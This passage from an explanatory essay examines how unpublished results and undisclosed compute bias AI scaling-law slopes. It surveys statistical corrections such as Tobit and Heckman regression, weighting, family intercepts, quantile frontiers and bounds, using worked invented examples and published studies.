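2. Choose a true slope and a scatter, and draw a score for every model.
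3. Delete results according to the suspected rule.
4. Refit the line, and record its slope and the spread and skewness of the residuals in each band of compute.
5. Repeat this a thousand times, then adjust the true slope and the strictness of the rule until the simulated fits match the real one.

If the real spread or skewness falls outside nearly all of the simulated values, the suspected filter can't explain the data, at least with the kind of scatter simulated. Repeating the simulation without deleting anything shows how often the checks indicate bias when there is none.

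The same approach works for errors in the compute or size figures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's data in four ways and refitted the law each time. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponent for model size almost unchanged. Adding a constant to every count gave exponents from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the constant. Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty and lowered the exponent a little. Stretching the range of sizes, so that large models appeared larger and small ones smaller, reduced the exponent in proportion to the stretch. Misstating compute by the same factor of two everywhere should therefore have little effect on the slope, but errors that change with scale can bias it.

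The main weakness of these simulations is that their scatter is invented. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) offers data closer to real training. Its benchmarks for testing scaling analyses draw on 4,524 checkpoints of language models and 8,024 of vision-language models. An analyst could delete results from such data according to a suspected selection rule and measure how much the slope changes. The data would still lack most of the differences between labs that make pooled data hard to interpret.

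Several filters may pass the test, and they can imply opposite corrections. For example, an analyst might have the same thirteen invented models, with a fitted slope of 1.14, but not know how they came about. There are three models at each of x = 0, 1 and 2, two at x = 3 (with performance of 3 and 4) and two at x = 4 (with 4 and 5), so the spread in performance narrows as compute rises.

| What happened | True slope | Compute for one more unit | Error in the fitted slope |
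|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing, and large models vary less | 1.14 | 7.5× | none |
| The worst model is missing at x = 3 and at x = 4 | 1.00 | 10× | 14% too steep |
| The best model is missing at x = 3 and at x = 4 | 1.30 | 5.9× | 12% too shallow |

All three histories produce the same thirteen points, so an analyst can't tell from those points which history produced them. In the last history, typical performance rises by two units between x = 2 and x = 3, perhaps because of a better method, and by one unit at every other step. With hundreds of models, an analyst might be able to use the skewness as evidence for one history, but only by assuming that the full scatter was symmetrical.

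Finding a few of the missing models would do more to distinguish the histories. If a former employee or a late paper revealed a model at x = 3 with a performance of 2, that would rule out the last history, in which the worst model at x = 3 scored 3. A hidden model at x = 3 with a performance of 5 would rule out the second history.

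## Which corrections work, and what do they assume?

When the same published points fit several histories, as the thirteen invented models did, no formula can recover the true slope from the points alone. A correction needs information from outside the data, such as the score above which results go unpublished, or a rule that makes some labs report more than others. If that information is wrong, the corrected slope can be further from the true one than the uncorrected slope was.

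### When the limit is known

Tobit regression is for scores that an analyst knows only to lie beyond some limit. James Tobin devised it in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods, where many households spend nothing. As before, let y = a + bx + u, where u is normal with standard deviation σ. The analyst searches for the a, b and σ that make the data most probable. A model with an exact score contributes

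(1/σ) · φ((y − a − bx)/σ)

to that probability, and a model known only to have scored c or more contributes

1 − Φ((c − a − bx)/σ)

In truncated regression the analyst knows the limit but has no list of the missing models. Each observed score then has to be compared with the chance of landing below the limit at all:

(1/σ) · φ((y − a − bx)/σ) / Φ((c − a − bx)/σ)

Both methods can be tried on the fifteen invented models, with the three best large ones missing and a limit of 4.

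| Treatment of the three missing models | What the analyst must know | Slope | Compute for one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | nothing | 0.80 | 18× |
| Truncated regression | the limit | 0.86 | 15× |
| Enter each as exactly 4 | the limit and each model's compute | 0.93 | 12× |
| Tobit regression | the limit and each model's compute | 1.05 | 9× |

Truncated regression removes less than a third of the bias here. It has to infer the number of missing models from the shape of the remaining scatter, which is hard to estimate from twelve points. It would do much better with hundreds of models and normally distributed scatter. Tobit regression overcorrects slightly because the invented scatter isn't normal.

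METR's 16-hour limit is close to an ideal case for Tobit regression, since METR publishes the limit and analysts know which models measured above it. Those measurements are unreliable, though, so a model's true value could still be below 16 hours. Labs that withhold results don't announce a limit, and they probably don't all use the same one. Truncated regression can also make the slope too steep when no models are missing. If scores level off because a benchmark is nearly saturated, the method treats the flattening as an effect of missing models.

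### Modelling the decision to report

Most selection has no sharp limit. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* handles it with ordinary regression by treating the bias as the result of a missing variable, the average u among reported models. Heckman's method first estimates this variable, then adds it to the regression.

1. Take all the models known to exist, with or without a score, and fit a probit regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome using the bell curve. It gives each model an index w, so that its chance of having a score is Φ(w).
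2. Among the models with scores, regress performance on x and on λ = φ(w)/Φ(w), which is largest for models that were unlikely to report.

The second regression estimates

E[y | x, reported] = a + bx + ρσλ

where ρ is the correlation between the unobserved influences on performance and those on reporting. A positive coefficient on λ means that reported models are better than typical models with the same compute.

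The Heckman correction works best with a variable that affects reporting but not performance. Economists first used the method to study women's wages, which they could observe only for women with jobs. Having children affects whether a woman takes a job, and they could assume that it doesn't affect the wage an employer would offer her. For AI models, a similar variable might be whether a conference requires authors to report every model they trained. The correction would fail if this rule drove away authors with weak results, because the papers submitted under it would then show better performance for a reason other than compute.

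Without such a variable, only the curvature of λ separates selection from the effect of compute. Suppose w falls steadily from 2 to 0 over five equally spaced levels of compute, with the same number of reported models at each level. The correlation between λ and x is then 0.98, and including λ makes the standard error of the slope more than four times as large. A small departure from normality could also change the estimate considerably.

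Heckman's first step also needs a list of unreported models and their compute, so it can't cover most secret training runs. It is hard to apply even to public models, because compute is the figure most often missing.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

An analyst who knows how likely each result was to enter the dataset can weight it by one over that probability. Suppose there are two copies of each of the fifteen invented models, and labs publish both copies of every model except the disappointing ones at x = 3 and x = 4, for which they publish only one. The fitted slope is then 1.06. Counting each of those single published copies twice brings the slope back to exactly 1.

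Now suppose that labs publish all the scores but withhold the compute figures for the same two models. The analyst doesn't know that these models are large, so they can estimate the chance of disclosure only from the scores. Five of the six models that scored 2 have a compute figure, as do five of the six that scored 3, so each of those ten gets a weight of 1.2. The slope falls only to 1.04. Weighting by score would work if disclosure depended on score alone, but here it also depends on compute. Including the developer and release date in the estimate might help, because both are public and related to compute.

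Weighting can't restore a kind of result that never appears in the sample. If the best-funded labs disclose no compute figures, their models have no chance of inclusion, and weighting other labs' models can't make up for their absence unless the analyst assumes that the labs are alike. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because one model with a 2% chance of inclusion counts as fifty models.

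### A separate intercept for each model family

A dataset can be complete and still give the wrong slope, if developers with more compute also have better methods. One remedy is to give each model family its own height but make all families share a slope:

log(error) = α_f − β · log(compute)

When each family has its own intercept, the analyst estimates β only from comparisons within families. A family with a single model doesn't affect the estimate, because its intercept can fit that model's result exactly.

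Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, used a version of this for 12 benchmarks and 30 families of language models. They assumed that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, produce all the benchmark scores, and modelled each skill as

skill = α_f + β₁ · ln(s) + β₂ · ln(t) + β₃ · ln(s) · ln(t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. They borrowed this form from stochastic frontier analysis, which economists use to measure how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. The intercept α_f absorbs whatever is peculiar to a family, including the quality of its data and any training after the main run. Polo and colleagues can estimate it from one model, so they can predict how a larger member of the family would score before anyone trains it.

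Fitting a shared slope assumes that all model families gain equally from scale. Ruan and colleagues also let the slope vary by family, but most families have too few model sizes to estimate separate slopes. A shared slope is a reasonable compromise if families scale alike, though the LSTM and Transformer experiments suggest that very different designs may not.

An analyst also has to define a family narrowly. In the earlier example of three labs, each lab trained one model a year and increased its compute tenfold each time. With a separate intercept for each lab, a regression can't separate the effects of compute and date because the two always increase together within a lab. Comparing several model sizes trained with the same recipe at the same time avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the developer tuned the small sizes badly or released only the sizes that turned out well.

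*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses random intercepts, which treat family differences as draws from a common distribution. This makes estimates more stable for families with few models. But an ordinary random-intercept model also uses comparisons between families to estimate the slope, so part of the original bias returns if the better families are also the larger ones.

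### Capabilities in place of compute

Ruan and colleagues developed an approach that can use models without compute figures. They started with 77 base models from 21 families and summarised their scores on standard benchmarks with three numbers, found by principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores that vary most between models. The three numbers captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone nearly 80%. Within families, that first number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. In symbols,

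S ≈ θ_f · log(C) + ν_f

where S is a capability, C is training compute, and the family sets both θ_f and ν_f. A second equation, an S-curve shared by every family, then predicts harder tasks from S.

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Capabilities predicted these results much better than compute did. The team also published its fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next models came out, and checked them that September on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The second equation doesn't require a compute figure, so they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models even though its developer had never disclosed its compute.

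The method used by Ruan and colleagues removes the need to drop secretive labs, but it can only predict a model's performance on a hard test from its scores on easier ones, rather than from compute, so the model must already have been trained. To express a capability as compute, they estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. That estimate relies on a line fitted to three model sizes from one family, so any error in the slope carries over to every other model.

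### An outside influence on compute

An instrument is something that changes a lab's compute but not the quality of its methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* suggests finding one but doesn't name a candidate. With an instrument Z, the slope is

b = Cov(Z, y) / Cov(Z, x)

Late chip deliveries are a possible instrument for compute. Suppose that delayed labs train with 0.5 fewer orders of magnitude of compute on average, and their models perform 0.5 units worse. The estimated slope is then 1. But if engineers respond to the shortage by finding efficiency savings worth 0.1 units, performance falls by only 0.4 units and the estimated slope is 0.8. Export controls on chips may have the same problem, because they give labs a lasting reason to work on efficiency.

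The instrument also has to have a large effect on compute. If it explains little of the difference in compute between labs, even a slight correlation with quality can heavily bias the estimate. Nor does it correct for unreported results. If delayed labs tend to cancel announcements of disappointing models, the published results still overstate how well those labs did.

### Bounds

Sometimes no correction is believable, and the analyst can only work out which slopes remain possible. Suppose the analyst of the fifteen models knows that one model at x = 3 and two at x = 4 are missing, but not their scores. If each score must lie between 2 and 6, the complete data could have any slope from 0.60 to 1.27, so one more unit of performance could take between 6 and 46 times the compute. Learning that all three scored at least 4 would raise the lowest possible slope to 0.93 and reduce the most compute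 that one more unit could take from 46 times to 12 times.

These bounds require a count of the missing models, or at least an upper limit on that count. They cover the uncertainty about missing results but not the chance variation between models. A range of 6 to 46 is too wide for many purposes, but a single slope from a Heckman model with no good excluded variable is no more informative, because its apparent precision comes from an assumption about the shape of a distribution.

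### Fitting the frontier instead of the average

Another option is to estimate a quantity that the missing results affect less. In the fifteen-model example, hiding the costly failures left the frontier's slope at 1, but hiding the best large models halved it. The frontier is therefore a good choice for an analyst who suspects that the hidden results are failures rather than successes.

These effects are easy to calculate if the scatter is normally distributed. The table shows their sizes at one level of compute when a third of the models are missing.

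| Models missing | Shift in the average | Shift in the 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Worst third | +0.55σ | +0.16σ |
| Best third | −0.55σ | −1.66σ |

Using only the best model at each level of compute can also bias the slope, because the best result is usually better when there are more models to choose from. Suppose the true slope is 1, σ is 1, and the number of models falls from 100 at the lowest level of compute to 50, 25, 10 and 5 at the higher ones. A line fitted to the best results then has an expected slope of 0.66, even though no results are missing.

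Quantile regression avoids this by fitting a curve that a chosen share τ of models should fall below. For a model with score y and a curve with height q at that compute, the penalty is

τ · (y − q) if the model is above the curve

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if it is below

Quantile regression at τ = 0.98 penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, so the total penalty is smallest when about 2% of models lie above the curve. The 98th-percentile curve does not depend on how many models people happened to train, but estimating it takes a lot of data, since only about one in a sample of fifty models lies above the curve.

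In 2020, Thompson and colleagues fitted the ImageNet error rate that only the best tenth of models beat at a given amount of compute. They got an exponent of 11, compared with 9 for the average. In their revision, the exponents were 11.9 (interval 10.6 to 13.5) for the best tenth and 12.1 for the average.

The gap between the two exponents doesn't show which results are missing. In 2020 the frontier had the higher exponent, which means its slope was flatter than the average. In the fifteen-model example, the frontier is flatter than the average both when the large failures are missing (1.00 against 1.14) and when the best large models are missing (0.50 against 0.80), so either omission could explain the 2020 gap. Chance could also explain it, because only about five of the 51 models were beyond the frontier line. The close match in 2022 is some reassurance that hidden failures didn't badly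 distort the average, but only about eight models determine the frontier in that comparison.

### Prescriptive Scaling

Zhang and colleagues used far more data in their February 2026 study of language-model frontiers. They took about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and evaluated about 2,000 more models themselves. (They give the second figure as both 2,000 and 2,400, and their breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346.) Most of these models are modified versions of a few well-known base models, and each gets the compute figure of its base. The leaderboard data include 633 versions of Llama 3 8B alone. The dataset therefore shows in detail how much models with the same compute can differ, but it has far fewer distinct compute values than models.

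They fitted the 98th percentile with an S-curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L · 1 / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and β can't be negative. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B shows why they avoided the maximum. It scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%. The top-scoring model's name includes "Benchmaxx", and its score may reflect preparation for the test more than what a model of that size can usually do.

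To test the curves, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against the models from the next period. If a curve holds, 98% of the later models should fall below it. On four benchmarks, covering difficult reasoning, graduate-level science, multi-step puzzles and broad knowledge, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that target. This is a good result, but the margin is loose, because a share of 96% would mean that 4% of models beat the curve, twice the intended 2%.

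Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The S-curve's average penalty was also about a fifth lower. Compute clearly helps to predict the frontier, though by less than the smooth curves might lead one to expect.

The curves held less well on competition mathematics, where later models beat them more often than expected, and in the earliest comparison on a test of following instructions. For the newly evaluated models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, the old curves again mostly stayed above the best scores, except in mathematics, where the frontier rose mainly at high compute. A forecast from the old mathematics curve would have underestimated how much additional compute could achieve with the newer methods.

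Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so the results show that the frontier was fairly stable over time at compute levels people had already used. They don't show that the S-curve has the right shape beyond the largest models. The data also consist mainly of open models, so the curve is too flat if private models have an advantage that grows with scale.

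They ran a smaller check on proprietary models with known compute, using public data from sources including Epoch AI. The frontier rose clearly with compute on graduate-level science questions but showed no visible gain on two mathematics tests. Saturation could explain the lack of gain in mathematics, as could new training methods that improve mathematics without a larger initial training run. Selection is also hard to rule out because so many compute figures are undisclosed.

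### Filling the gaps directly

The best correction for a missing score is often to run the test. Anyone with enough hardware can evaluate an old model whose weights are public, and can plan which models to test. Zhang and colleagues devised a method that picks models to minimize uncertainty in the curve and cover all levels of compute. It recovered nearly the same frontiers with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, and with 5% on two benchmarks. The method uses only each model's size and compute, not its score, to select models, so it shouldn't bias the slope in the way that voluntary leaderboard submissions can.

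Ruan and colleagues did something similar for their capability curves, choosing whole model families at a time, and found that 12 well-chosen models predicted almost as well as all 47. Neither plan helps with private models that a developer has withdrawn. New tests could also favor recent models, which may have seen the questions in training. Zhang and colleagues looked for such an advantage on a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear sign of it among 90 results (p = 0.15), though they couldn't exclude a modest advantage.

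Some gaps exist because nobody has trained the most informative model. In the three-lab example, the typical lab gains one unit of performance a year from compute and half a unit from better methods. Its models score 0, 1.5 and 3 in three successive years, and we can't tell from those scores how much of the gain came from compute and how much from methods. If the lab then trains a small model with the third year's methods and the first year's compute, it scores 1. This model scores two units less than the large model trained with the same methods and 100 times the compute, so the slope is one unit per tenfold increase in compute. The remaining unit of the three-unit gain comes from two years of better methods. The extra model uses only 1% as much compute as the largest one.

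Few labs have a commercial reason to train a small model with new methods, since it would be worse than what they already sell. They would also need to tune it properly for its size. If the new methods work better at large scale, a small run would understate their value, and someone would also have to fund a large model trained with old methods.

Publishing failed runs costs much less than doing new ones, because the failed runs already exist. A lab would need to report the compute, the score on a standard test and whether the run ended early, because a run that crashed halfway doesn't show what the full amount of compute could do. Publishing only the most interesting failures would introduce a new selection bias. A lab could avoid that by registering every run above a certain size before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Even if the lab later kept a score secret,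 analysts would know that the model existed and roughly how much compute it used, which is enough to calculate bounds on the trend.
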